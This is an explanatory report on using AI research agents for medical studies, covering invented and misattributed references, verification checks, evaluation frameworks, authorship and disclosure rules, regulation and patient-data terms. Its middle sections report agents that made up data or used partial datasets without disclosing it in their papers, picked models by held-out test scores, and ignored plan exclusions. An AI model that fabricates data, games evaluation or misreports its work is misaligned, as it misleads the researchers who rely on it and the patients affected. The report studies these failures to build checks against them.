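A language model writes text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Suppose an agent without a search tool is writing up the lactate study and needs a source for the claim that lactate on admission predicts death. Its training text contained thousands of references, so it can imitate their form. It may begin with a surname common in lactate research, continue with a title made of phrases from several real ones, and add a suitable journal and a recent year. Each part plausibly follows the parts before it, but no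 step checks whether the complete reference matches a real article.

The same process often gets famous articles right, because their exact details appear many times in the training text. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* that citations of well-known studies with distinctive titles were more often correct, while similar titles tended to blend into one. Some PubMed identifiers were wrong by a single digit.

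Invented references are hard to spot when their parts are real. Topaz told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that the audit began with his own mistake. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references, but the journal's editor found an invented one he had missed.

### How much retrieval helps

The main remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches a database such as PubMed and adds the records it finds to the model's input. The model can then copy a title and identifier instead of composing them. Data-to-paper used a stricter version, which lets the model cite only those records.

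Ordinary AI tools can do badly when asked for medical references, as *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* showed in March 2026. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 40 research articles at random from four leading medical journals. They gave each abstract to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek and asked each tool for ten related references, 2,000 in all. They then asked each tool to confirm the identifiers and links it had given, and checked the answers by hand.

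For 47.8% of the references, every check failed: the DOI (a permanent identifier for online articles), the PubMed identifier, the Google Scholar link, and whether the original article cited the same work. The rate ranged from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. These failures can include real articles as well as invented ones, because a real article with wrong identifiers also fails if the original article didn't cite it. The tools date from 2025. The study lists DeepSeek's model as GPT-4, an OpenAI model, so it is not entirely clear which versions it tested.

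Three other tests counted invented references directly. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, switched off web search and asked three models for references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. Bernstein and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 about orthopaedic guidelines and let it search the web. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three models with downloadable weights access to ten biomedical databases and asked them unsolved research questions.

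| Test | Access to sources | References | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi | None | 300 | 28.3% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Web search, if the model chose to use it | 2,736 | 7.1% |
| Jeong | Ten biomedical databases | 4,863 | 0.7% |

The models and questions differed, so retrieval does not explain the whole decline. Without search, the rate of invented references varied by model, from 8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 50% for Grok-4. Bernstein and colleagues also counted real studies as invented if PubMed did not list them, which makes their figure somewhat too high. Even so, a rate below 1% with database access is a large improvement.

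Newer models also invent fewer references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's references were fake. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, but some other recent models still invented them.

Retrieval helps only if the agent uses it. On one of Jeong's harder question sets, two of the three models gave more than 60% of their answers without searching. Most of the references that one of them invented were clinical trial registration numbers it had supplied from memory.

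### Real papers cited for things they do not say

Jeong also checked whether the cited articles supported the claims. One answer put the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 at about 91%, which is roughly right, but the PubMed identifier it cited belongs to an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines. The misattributed numbers in *Into the Unknown* were likewise real but belonged to something else.

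An LLM judge found that 15.9% of the real references did not support the claim they were cited for. A second judge, from a different developer, put the share at 10.6%. Even at the lower rate, there were about 14 misused references for every invented one. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, but a test on 149 full articles gave a similar rate of 16.1%. Medical experts have not yet confirmed these figures, and non-specialists who checked a sample flagged fewer cases.

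Agents in other fields have the same problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of general research tasks in which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims, depending on the system.

Human authors also misuse sources. CIDRAP cites earlier reviews that found errors of some kind in about one in four references in medical journals. Jeong's test had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents are worse at this than human authors.

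### From a review to a guideline: a hypothetical case

Suppose a doctor writes a review of lactate testing in sepsis and asks a chatbot to strengthen one paragraph. The chatbot adds that repeating the test every two hours reduced deaths in a randomised trial, and it supplies a reference, but the trial does not exist. The peer reviewers recognise the listed authors' names, find the claim plausible and don't look up the reference.

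A second review repeats the claim and copies the reference from the first. A hospital association then writes a guideline on sepsis. It searches thoroughly for evidence on antibiotics, but relies on the two reviews for a minor recommendation on monitoring. The reviews appear to agree, so the association recommends a test every two hours. Patients have more blood taken, nurses have less time for other work, and no trial has shown any benefit.

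A careful systematic review would probably break this chain, because extracting results requires the full text of each trial, and an invented trial has none. A real trial cited for the wrong finding could get further, because anyone who looks it up will find an article.

Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, which found that guidelines and policy documents often cited them. Those papers may be unreliable, but they exist, unlike invented references. Topaz says some of the invented references his team found already appear in systematic reviews that inform care.

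### What an automatic check can catch

The simplest check, whether a reference's identifier leads to an article, is too weak. The vaccine reference above would pass it, and three of the 85 invented references in Seifi and Seyfi's test also had working identifiers. A better check is to compare the reference's title, authors and year with the record behind the identifier, then search for the title in several databases. This catches most invented references and also helps correct ordinary mistakes in real ones.

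Such a check raises many false alarms. After Zhao and colleagues removed sources such as websites and cleaned up the titles, 1.54% of references across their archives still had no match in two large databases. At that rate, almost half of all papers with 40 references would have at least one unmatched reference, even if every source were real. A Google Scholar search resolved some of these cases, but a journal that automatically rejected papers with unmatched references would still turn away honest authors who cite old books or small journals in other languages.

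The code that checks references can also fail silently. Jeong's first version overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold because it counted an article as missing whenever a database temporarily refused a request.

Invented references can also contaminate the databases. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Their own system accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it could accept an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

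Sabine Kleinert, an editor at The Lancet, said in an interview (林, 2026, *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*) that the journal group already screens submissions for references it can't find in databases, but that current tools do not reliably detect the most realistic invented references. Journals without such screening let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

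A database lookup can show that an article exists, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. OpenLens AI's literature check would therefore keep a misused reference to a real article. When the check deletes an invented reference, the claim may stay in the text without a source. A language model can compare the claim with the article's abstract, but Jeong's two judges differed by a third on how many references failed, so a person still has to open the article and look for a passage that supports the claim.

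## How to check a study carried out by agents

Most of the errors described so far leave a trace, for example in a row count, a model formula, a log or a reference list. A checking procedure makes sure someone looks in those places before anyone relies on the paper.

Suppose a doctor asks a research agent to use MIMIC-IV to study deaths in intensive care. The agent has to use a Cox model to estimate how lactate on admission relates to death within 30 days, and build a second model that predicts those deaths from first-day data. The table lists the checks for this study, with rough estimates of how long each would take an analyst who knows the database. "Tested" means researchers have tried the check on work by AI systems.

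| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: fixed plan | Vague cohort rules; choices made after seeing results | Code that departs from the plan | 1 day | Tested on patient data, with mixed results |
| Before: trial with a known answer | Wrong variables, units or formulas | Confounding; gaps in the real records | Half a day | Tested on economic data |
| Before and after: shuffled outcomes | Patients in both training and test data; variables built from the outcome | Leaks already in the records | Computer time | Similar test tried in machine learning |
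| During: saved logs and code versions | Hidden reruns; swapped datasets | Errors the reader does not recognise | Half a day to read | Tested in machine learning |
| During: patient counts at each filter | Faulty joins; lost patients | Wrong formulas | Minutes | Proposed |
| During: count of all analyses | Selective reporting | Analyses run outside the system | Minutes | Proposed |
| After: independent rewrite | Errors in the cohort or main model | Errors in the plan | 2 days | Comparison with an existing analysis tested on patient data |
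| After: formula against plan | Extra or missing variables | A wrong cohort | Minutes | Tested on patient data |
| After: assumption tests | Hazard ratios that change over time | A wrong cohort; leakage | 1 hour | Tested on patient data |
| After: direction of effects | Reversed effects | Bugs that exaggerate a real effect | Minutes | Proposed |
| After: tracing numbers | Misattributed and invented numbers | Correctly copied results of a faulty analysis | 1 hour | Tested outside medicine |
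| After: opening references | Invented and misused references | Relevant studies left out | Half a day | Tested on AI-written text |

### A plan that leaves no gaps

An agent usually fills a gap in the plan without asking, so the plan has to settle details that a human colleague would raise. For this study, it could include these rules:

- Include adults in their first intensive care stay with a lactate value from arrival up to and including 24 hours.
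- Keep patients who died on the day of admission.
- Leave the number of lactate tests out of the formula, because patients who survive longer have time for more tests.
- Write all code in R.

Wu and colleagues, who ran the Moorfields test, advise against words such as "may" and "if appropriate" in instructions, because an agent can treat the instruction as optional. They also recommend giving a reason for each exclusion. Their own detailed plan gave reasons, but every completed run still included the injection count, which the plan had excluded. A short program that stops the run if a forbidden variable appears in the formula would probably be safer, though this is untested.

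A fixed plan also keeps the reported uncertainty accurate. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports how often this happened in 2,000 simulated experiments on non-medical data, with analyses proposed by two language models. Intervals from analyses fixed before the data arrived contained the true value 94.9% and 95.0% of the time. Intervals from the most significant of several analyses of the same data contained it 92.0% and 92.5% of the time, which means they missed it about one and a half times as often.

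### A trial with a known answer

Before the real run, a statistician can test the agent on data with a known effect. The statistician keeps the real patients and their lactate values but replaces their survival times with simulated ones, in which each extra millimole of lactate per litre multiplies the death rate by 1.20. Code that follows the plan should give a hazard ratio close to 1.20, while code that uses the highest lactate of the stay or mixes up units will probably give a different one. A second test with a true ratio of 1.00 shows whether the estimate changes with the data or stays at the value the medical literature suggests.

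*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a well-known dataset about a job training programme. Language models may have memorised the programme's true effect on earnings, $1,794, so the researchers disguised the data and shifted the true effect by different amounts. The model's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of shift, so it was working from the data and not repeating a memorised answer. But the estimates were inaccurate, and even when the model could write and run its own code, its error was not reliably smaller than the effect itself.

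### Shuffled outcomes

To check the prediction model, the analyst can randomly shuffle the 30-day outcomes among all patients and rerun all of the agent's code. The records can then no longer predict who is listed as dead, so a sound model should have a concordance near 0.5 on patients held out of training.

How near depends on the number of patients. Suppose there are 3,000 held-out patients, and 300 of them are listed as dead. By chance alone, the concordance varies with a standard deviation of

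√((300 + 2,700 + 1) / (12 × 300 × 2,700)) ≈ 0.018

so about 95% of sound runs should fall between 0.47 and 0.53.

Now suppose a faulty join has created copies of some patients, and one in five held-out patients also appears in the training data. A flexible model can memorise these patients along with their shuffled outcomes. It ranks the deaths it has memorised above everyone else and the survivors it has memorised below everyone else. In 1 − 0.8² = 36% of pairs, the model has memorised at least one of the two patients and ranks the pair correctly. It gets half of the other 64% right by chance. The concordance is

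0.36 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.68

which is about ten standard deviations above 0.5 and clearly points to a fault.

Shuffling the outcomes reveals duplicated patients only if the analyst shuffles before the join, when there is one outcome per patient. After the join, the copies of a patient get different outcomes and the score stays near 0.5. The test also misses duplicates with a three-variable Cox model, which can't memorise patients, so the analyst has to find them by checking the row count.

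A score near 0.5 after the outcomes are shuffled does not rule out leakage. The cardiac arrest code from the OpenLens AI example would pass this test, because shuffling breaks the link between the code and the deaths. The deletion test described with that example is needed to catch the leak. Shuffling does expose a variable that the agent's own program builds from the outcome, because the program then builds it from the shuffled outcome.

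*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes a similar test of two systems that automate machine-learning research. The systems were given a classification task in which 20% or 30% of the correct answers had been flipped at random, so a sound model should agree with no more than about 80% or 70% of the answers in the test data. One of 20 runs by a system called Agent Laboratory scored 71% against a limit of 70%, and its code had used only part of the dataset. In another run, the system had made up its own data but scored only 66%, so the test missed it. Neither run's paper disclosed the problem.

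### Records kept during the run

The program that runs the agent's code can record how many rows, patients and deaths remain after each filter. For the mortality study, the record might look like this:

| Filter | Rows | Patients | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adult intensive care stays | 70,000 | 50,000 | 5,500 |
| First stay only | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,500 |
| Lactate value within 24 hours | 27,300 | 26,000 | 3,900 |
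| Survival time above zero | 26,600 | 25,400 | 3,300 |

These invented figures show two errors. After the first-stay filter, each patient should have one row, but the lactate join added 1,300 extra rows. The last filter then removes 600 patients, all of whom died. They make up 2% of the cohort but 15% of the deaths. A similar record would have exposed the extra rows in one of the Moorfields runs.

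Saved logs and code make other faults easier to find. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether automated studies contained certain faults, such as selective reporting. It was right in 51% of cases when it saw only the paper, about the same as chance, and in 74% when it also saw the logs and code.

The running program should also count every analysis, including the ones the agent abandons. If the agent tried 40 models and reports one, the paper has to give both numbers so that readers can judge the result. But counting can't stop the agent from choosing a model because it does well on the held-out patients. Luo and colleagues tested for this by giving each system's selection mechanism five finished experiments with their test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the best training results had the worst test score. Both systems tended to choose experiments with strong test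 scores even when the training and validation results were weak. In the mortality study, the analyst can prevent this by keeping the held-out patients' outcomes in a file the agent cannot open and scoring only one final model.

Automatic checks can themselves fail silently. Nguyen and Bagci found that an early version of their number checker did nothing when it ran out of time, which looked the same as passing. Planting one known error at the start shows whether a check is working.

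### Rewriting the analysis and reading the results

The check that takes the most work is to have a second analyst write the code for the cohort and the main model from the plan alone. The two analysts then compare their hazard ratios and their lists of patient IDs, since two cohorts of 26,000 can contain different people.

The second analyst should do their own analysis before seeing the agent's code. When Nguyen and Bagci audited numbers in papers by agents, an auditor who could read the agent's calculations reported 40 errors. A repeat audit without access to the calculations disagreed on 17 of those errors. In about ten of the 17, the first auditor had followed the agent in calculating a slightly different quantity.

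Comparing the model formula with the plan takes a few minutes, and it would have caught the injection count in all eight of the guided Moorfields runs. The agent in that test ran assumption tests almost every time once the researchers asked for them, so the plan should require them. The plan should also specify what to do if an assumption fails, because otherwise the agent has to choose a remedy after seeing the results. For example, if the hazard ratio for lactate changes over time, the plan could require the paper to report one ratio for the first two days and another for the remaining 28.

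Before seeing any results, a clinician should write down the expected direction and rough size of each effect. Wu and colleagues propose a "clinical sanity check" of the results, and recording expectations in advance makes a surprise harder to explain away. The size matters because a bug can exaggerate a real effect, as it did in EpidemIQs. An unexpected result may still be right, but it is a reason to recheck the code.

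Recalculating the numbers in a manuscript takes little work if the agent has supplied code for each one. Nguyen and Bagci had people recompute 122 numbers, including all those that the automatic check had flagged. The automatic check had caught 14 of the 16 errors they found, but it had also flagged 27 numbers that they judged correct. Two people who independently recomputed 50 numbers disagreed about three, so some numbers are hard even for people to judge.

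Checking references takes longer, at six minutes each or four hours for 40. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o wrote six reviews on mental health. Of the 176 references in those reviews, 35 did not exist, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors.

References need checking even when the finding is correct. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam but invented or misrepresented a third of its references, including some cited for correct answers.

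### The seven-part framework

A hospital that wants to use the same agent for many studies also needs to know where that agent tends to fail. Wu and colleagues propose a seven-part framework for testing an agent or a new version of its model. The last column applies it to the mortality study.

| Part | What the evaluators do | In the mortality study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference analysis | Use a real dataset with a validated analysis | Choose an unpublished analysis that the hospital's statisticians have checked |
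| 2. Separate stages | Assess the question, plan, analysis, results text and summary separately | Do not let a good plan make up for a wrong cohort |
| 3. Levels of instruction | Give the agent only the data, then the aim, then a full plan | See whether exact lactate rules correct the cohort |
| 4. Code review | Inspect formulas, inclusion rules and row structure, and ask for diagnostic tests | Look for duplicate stays and late lactate values |
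| 5. Plan against code | Compare the code directly with the plan | Check that the number of lactate tests is not in the formula |
| 6. Clinical review | Have an expert check effect directions, causal language and plausibility | Question any result in which high lactate appears protective |
| 7. Error list | Turn recurring errors into a checklist for later versions | Check whether a new model still drops deaths on day zero |

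The framework is a proposal based on one dataset and one model. It depends on a reliable reference analysis, and the Moorfields reference had problems. It doesn't set a number of runs or a pass mark, so a hospital has to choose both. Even if 20 runs produce no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

### The limits of human review

The checks in the first table add up to about five working days, for a study that an agent might finish overnight. Wu and colleagues call this a "verification time-tax" and argue that it offsets much of the time saved, but they did not measure it.

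A small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital did measure the time for a simpler task. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports that 17 doctors wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients, either from scratch or by correcting AI drafts. Summaries took 59 seconds less with a draft, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more, and referrals took longer. Correcting a draft may save more time in research, where an agent's draft can replace weeks of coding.

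The time estimates also assume that an expert does the checking. In the Moorfields test, a researcher with six years' experience in clinical data analysis checked the code, and one of the original study's authors confirmed the findings. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly benefit experienced data scientists, who can audit code quickly, and that they are riskiest for novices. A doctor without a statistician could save the logs and count the patients, but would struggle with the independent rewrite.

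People may also trust a fluent text too easily. In a 2026 study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, 20 doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims. The other half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, reports how often the doctors said they would act on them:

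| Abstracts | Ratings | Would act |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40 | 31 (78%) |
| False | 40 | 23 (58%) |

A doctor's willingness to act was a poor guide to whether an abstract was true. Of the 54 ratings in which a doctor would have acted, 23 were for false abstracts. Doctors were only 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one, and the 95% confidence interval (0.98 to 1.85) just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

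Yesil's study is evidence that doctors can't reliably spot a false claim by reading a plausible abstract. It doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that polished writing tricked them, because it didn't compare polished with clumsy writing. GPT-5 wrote all the abstracts, and the true and false ones scored almost the same for structure and grammar. Doctors were more willing to act on abstracts they rated as better structured, but grammar made no difference. The doctors had no data or code to check, and they answered a survey instead of treating patients.

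Readers also can't reliably recognise AI writing. In Northwestern University's *When ChatGPT writes scientific abstracts, can it fool study reviewers?* (2023), reviewers spotted 68% of ChatGPT's abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. In *Confidence without consensus*, eight urologists recognised 49.3% of abstracts by newer models. Medical experts in *The detectability paradox* were right about 60% of the time when judging whether a person or a machine had written a medical report. A reviewer therefore can't use style to decide which papers need closer checking, though these results don't show that the AI texts were wrong.

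### A second model as reviewer

A second language model could save some of the experts' time. The best evidence for this comes from auditors with access to the raw data. Nguyen and Bagci tested Claude models on the numbers that people had recomputed by hand. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found four of the 16 errors when they asked it only to flag wrong numbers, and nine when they asked it how likely each number was to be wrong. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 found 12, and combining its results with the automatic recalculation revealed all 16.

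The researchers chose the cut-offs for the counts of nine and 12 after seeing the results, so those counts are somewhat optimistic. With a fixed cut-off of 50%, Opus found nine. In a separate test, the researchers planted errors in papers and sent Opus's findings to the agent revising the papers. This reduced the planted errors from 3.1 to 0.1 per paper, but the agent also changed 14 numbers that the original calculations supported. Thirteen of those came from one disputed count.

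Models do much worse when they are given only the finished text. In Nguyen and Bagci's experiment, the smallest of three reviewer models gave papers about the same average score with or without their experiments section and tables. Models do much better when they can compare two versions of a paper. Given an intact paper and a version with five wrong numbers, they chose the intact one in 88% to 94% of cases.

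Models may be less likely to question false claims written in clinical language. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a study of 20 models, published in The Lancet Digital Health, in which two doctors inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes from the MIMIC database. The models accepted the false statements in 46.1% of cases, compared with 8.9% for misinformation from Reddit, according to heise online's *Medical False Statements*. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that AI systems can treat "confident medical language as true by default", according to Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*. The most robust model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so current models may do better. Still, a reviewer that reads only an agent's confident clinical summary faces a similar risk.

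A good reason to check a study with a model from another developer is that it may not share the first model's habits, such as the strict inequality in the Moorfields runs. The audits by Nguyen and Bagci don't test whether this helps, because their writers and auditors were all Claude models. Different models can also disagree, as the two judges in *Into the Unknown* did, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right.

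For the mortality study, the second model would be most useful as an independent analyst. The doctor can give it the plan and the raw data, but not the first agent's code or manuscript, and ask it to build the cohort and fit the main model. A program then compares the two lists of patients, and a person examines the differences.

If both models misread the database in the same way, their lists will match. Someone who knows the database should therefore also check a random sample of patients against their original records. A sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one affected patient if the error affects one patient in ten, but only 18% if it affects one in a hundred.

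## Who is responsible: authors, journals, regulators and data holders

Suppose nobody runs these checks, and a journal publishes the lactate study with the faulty filter still in the code. The filter removed the 600 patients who died on the day of admission, so the paper probably understates the danger of high lactate. The doctor chose the question and wrote the plan, and a senior colleague helped to interpret the results. The agent did the analysis, and neither person read the code. A reader then writes to ask why nobody in the study died on the first day.

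### Can someone who has not read the code be an author?

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

- They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
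- They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
- They approved the final version.
- They agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and will see that questions about its accuracy or integrity get an answer.

None of the criteria mentions code. The doctor meets the first by designing the study and the next two by revising and approving the paper. The fourth is a promise to resolve future questions, which a person can make without having read any of the code. Doctors have long made this promise for analyses done by statisticians.

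A statistician who writes the code for a study is usually a co-author and can answer for it. ICMJE expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part of the work. An agent cannot take the statistician's place, because chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, new in January 2026, also tells authors to review AI-generated content carefully, which should include code.

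The most reasonable reading of the ICMJE rules is that an individual author does not have to read the code, but at least one author must be able to answer for it. The lactate paper does not meet that standard. But the rules do not state this explicitly for agents, and a doctor could sign the usual forms in good faith.

A paper produced by an unattended run might have no eligible author. If a person supplies only a dataset and the agent chooses the question, plans the study and writes the paper, that person has contributed little to the design. Downloading a public file is weak grounds for claiming to have acquired the data, and ICMJE does not accept general supervision alone as a reason for authorship.

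Another new rule may be more useful to editors than the authorship criteria. ICMJE (2026) now recommends that all authors be able to review the data behind the results, and adds that "Editors may ask which specific authors had access and participated in the analysis." For the lactate paper, an honest answer would be that no author took part in the analysis.

### What journals ask authors to disclose

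ICMJE asks authors to describe their use of AI in the cover letter and in the paper. They should report help with writing in the acknowledgements and any use of AI for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks users to name the tool and its purpose. ICMJE says that leaving this out "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances".

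The doctor could satisfy these rules by stating in one sentence that a named agent built the cohort and fitted the models. Readers would not learn from that sentence whether anyone had checked the code or how many models the agent had tried.

The JAMA Network, a leading group of medical journals, updated its policy in August 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the principle that authors "must be responsible for the accuracy of all content submitted to journals". RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary written with the help of AI, lists what the policy allows:

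| Use of AI | JAMA Network rule |
|---|---|
| Research methods | Allowed if the methods section describes it fully, with the software's name and version |
| Graphs of results | Allowed with a description in the figure legend |
| Literature searches and drafting | Allowed with disclosure in the acknowledgements |
| Grammar and spelling | Allowed without disclosure |
| Generating or formatting references | Not allowed |
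| Opinion pieces and letters to the editor | Not allowed |

Under these rules the doctor could submit the agent's Cox model but not its reference list. Data-to-paper and OpenLens AI both compile references, so their manuscripts would break the rule even if every cited article existed. The ban is understandable after the rise in invented references, and it makes a person handle each reference. But the rules are strictest about references, which any reader can look up. They require only a description of the analysis, though readers usually cannot check it.

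Some smaller journals have rules that deal directly with the use of AI for analysis. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of the Philippine ear, nose and throat journal PJOHNS, requires authors who use AI to carry out analysis or write code to report it in both the abstract and the methods, with the full prompt, the time of the query and the version of the tool. This works well for a single question to a chatbot, but an agent's software may send the model hundreds of prompts in one run, most of them containing output from earlier steps. The equivalent for an agent would be the complete log of the run.

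The *Declaration of generative AI in scientific writing* from BIJPS, a pharmacy journal at the University of Baghdad, covers only the writing process and explicitly excludes AI that analyses data. An author could therefore complete it by naming a grammar tool, without mentioning the agent that fitted the model.

All these rules depend on authors being candid. RheumNow notes that very few authors disclose AI use and that some fear a biased review if they do. Editors who treat disclosure as grounds for suspicion discourage other authors from disclosing.

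### When drug regulators' rules apply

No drug regulator would review the lactate paper, because nobody intends it to support a decision about a drug. A regulator would review the analysis if a company used an agent to analyse hospital records and submitted the result as evidence that its sepsis drug was safe.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written draft guidance for such cases. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance in a particular role. The guidance has seven steps, which the company might apply as follows:

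1. **Define the question.** Does the drug raise the risk of kidney failure?
2. **Define the AI's role.** The agent builds the cohort and fits a Cox model, and statisticians check both.
3. **Assess the risk.** A missed danger could harm patients, and the agent's analysis is the main evidence.
4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** A second analyst will build the cohort independently, and the two lists of patients must match.
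5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Document the results and any departures from the plan.** If the lists differ and the company relaxes its standard, it reports this.
7. **Decide whether the AI is adequate for this role.**

The amount of checking should match the risk, so an agent that only sorts files would need less evidence than this one.

The guidance excludes drug discovery, so it would not cover the Virtual Biotech's proposal for a lung cancer drug. It also excludes uses such as drafting a submission, but only if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A writer agent that reports a real number for the wrong group of patients affects the reported results, so drafting may not always be exempt.

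FDA's guidance is "not binding on FDA or the public", and companies may choose another approach that satisfies the law. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in mid-2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are". In November, FDA (2026) named a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority, using the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence".

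Europe's closest counterpart is a set of ten principles for AI in drug development, which the European Medicines Agency and the FDA published together in January 2026. The FDA says companies "can consider" them, so they too are voluntary.

Good clinical practice, the international standard for trials that test treatments on people, is stricter. It requires trial sponsors to validate their computer systems and keep a record of changes to the data, and sponsors remain responsible for work they contract out. But it doesn't cover studies of existing records.

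| Rules | Academic study of existing records | Evidence for a drug decision |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE recommendations | Apply if the journal follows them | Apply if the company also publishes a paper |
| FDA draft guidance | Does not apply | Applies, but is not binding |
| Joint US and European principles | Do not apply | Apply, but are voluntary |
| Good clinical practice | Does not apply | Applies to clinical trials |
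| Data holder's terms | Apply | Apply |

The lactate paper could still influence treatment if a guideline cited it. No regulator would have asked how the agent built the cohort.

### Where patient data may go

The doctor's duties to the data holder begin before the analysis. MIMIC-IV comes from PhysioNet, a data repository run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Under its licence, a user "will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else". The senior colleague and any second analyst therefore each need separate approval to review the data. In June 2026, PhysioNet warned of significant delays in approving applicants (*Latest News*).

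The company that runs a research agent's language model can also receive the data. The agent's program may run on a hospital computer while the model runs on the company's servers. When the agent's code prints the first five rows of a table to check the columns, the program sends those rows to the company as part of the model's input. Patient data can leave the hospital this way even if the doctor never decided to upload any.

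PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) is somewhat contradictory about whether researchers may send the data to a remote model. It first states that the data agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties through APIs, the connections that programs use to reach a remote model. It then sets conditions for using cloud services: the provider must not keep the data, train on it or let its staff read it. In practice, a remote model seems to be acceptable only if all these conditions hold. If researchers can't fully verify them, the document instructs them, "do not use the service".

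PhysioNet doesn't check or recommend any provider, although its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested particular services, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. The researcher now has to judge which services comply with PhysioNet's terms, and it is easy to get the details wrong. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that Anthropic's main connection for Claude can operate without storing data, but that its code-execution service keeps files for up to 30 days and its batch service keeps data for 29 days. An agent that ran the lactate analysis in that code-execution service would break PhysioNet's terms even if the doctor had a no-storage agreement for the model.

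Since 2025, US rules have restricted transfers of bulk health data to China, Russia and four other countries, and to people and organisations connected to them, as PhysioNet explains. A US researcher who sent records to a model service in one of those countries could break federal rules as well as the licence. Running a downloaded Chinese model on the hospital's own computers sends no patient data anywhere.

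PhysioNet strongly recommends such local models, which protect privacy better but may make more mistakes. All the papers that passed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* came from closed models, which run on their developers' servers, but half of the closed models had no passes. Fisher-R1's results on single statistical tests suggest that the difference between local and closed models can be small on narrower tasks.

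A third option is to separate the code from the data. A strong remote model could write and debug the code on the small public demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, and the doctor would then run the finished program on the full database with no model connected. But the small sample may contain no patient who died on the day of admission, in which case the faulty filter would remove nobody until the real run. The doctor would have to spot the loss in the patient counts without the agent's help.

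Researchers who save everything an agent produces must also follow the data terms when they share it. The licence requires users to put the code behind a publication in an open repository, so a reader of the lactate paper could find the faulty filter. But an agent's log can contain patients' records, and PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) requires researchers to treat anything derived from the database as sensitive and share it only under the original agreement. The safest course is to publish the code and the patient counts and keep the full log where only approved users can read it.

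Hospitals set their own rules for using AI with records that still identify patients. Columbia University's *Attestation Language* allows such data to be used with AI tools on an approved list, while Mount Sinai forbids users to enter it into the hospital's ChatGPT service. Some data companies build AI into their own platforms, which can keep the records in one place, but the user still has to check the work. TriNetX tells its customers, "You remain responsible for validating any outputs before relying on them".

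### What an ethics committee reviews

Ethics committees review consent, privacy and the risk of harm to protect the people whose data or bodies a study uses. Because MIMIC-IV has no names, US institutions often exempt studies of it from full review. For a hospital's own identifiable records, the committee usually approves a protocol that describes who will see the data. Connecting a remote model changes who will see the data, so the doctor should ask the committee first.

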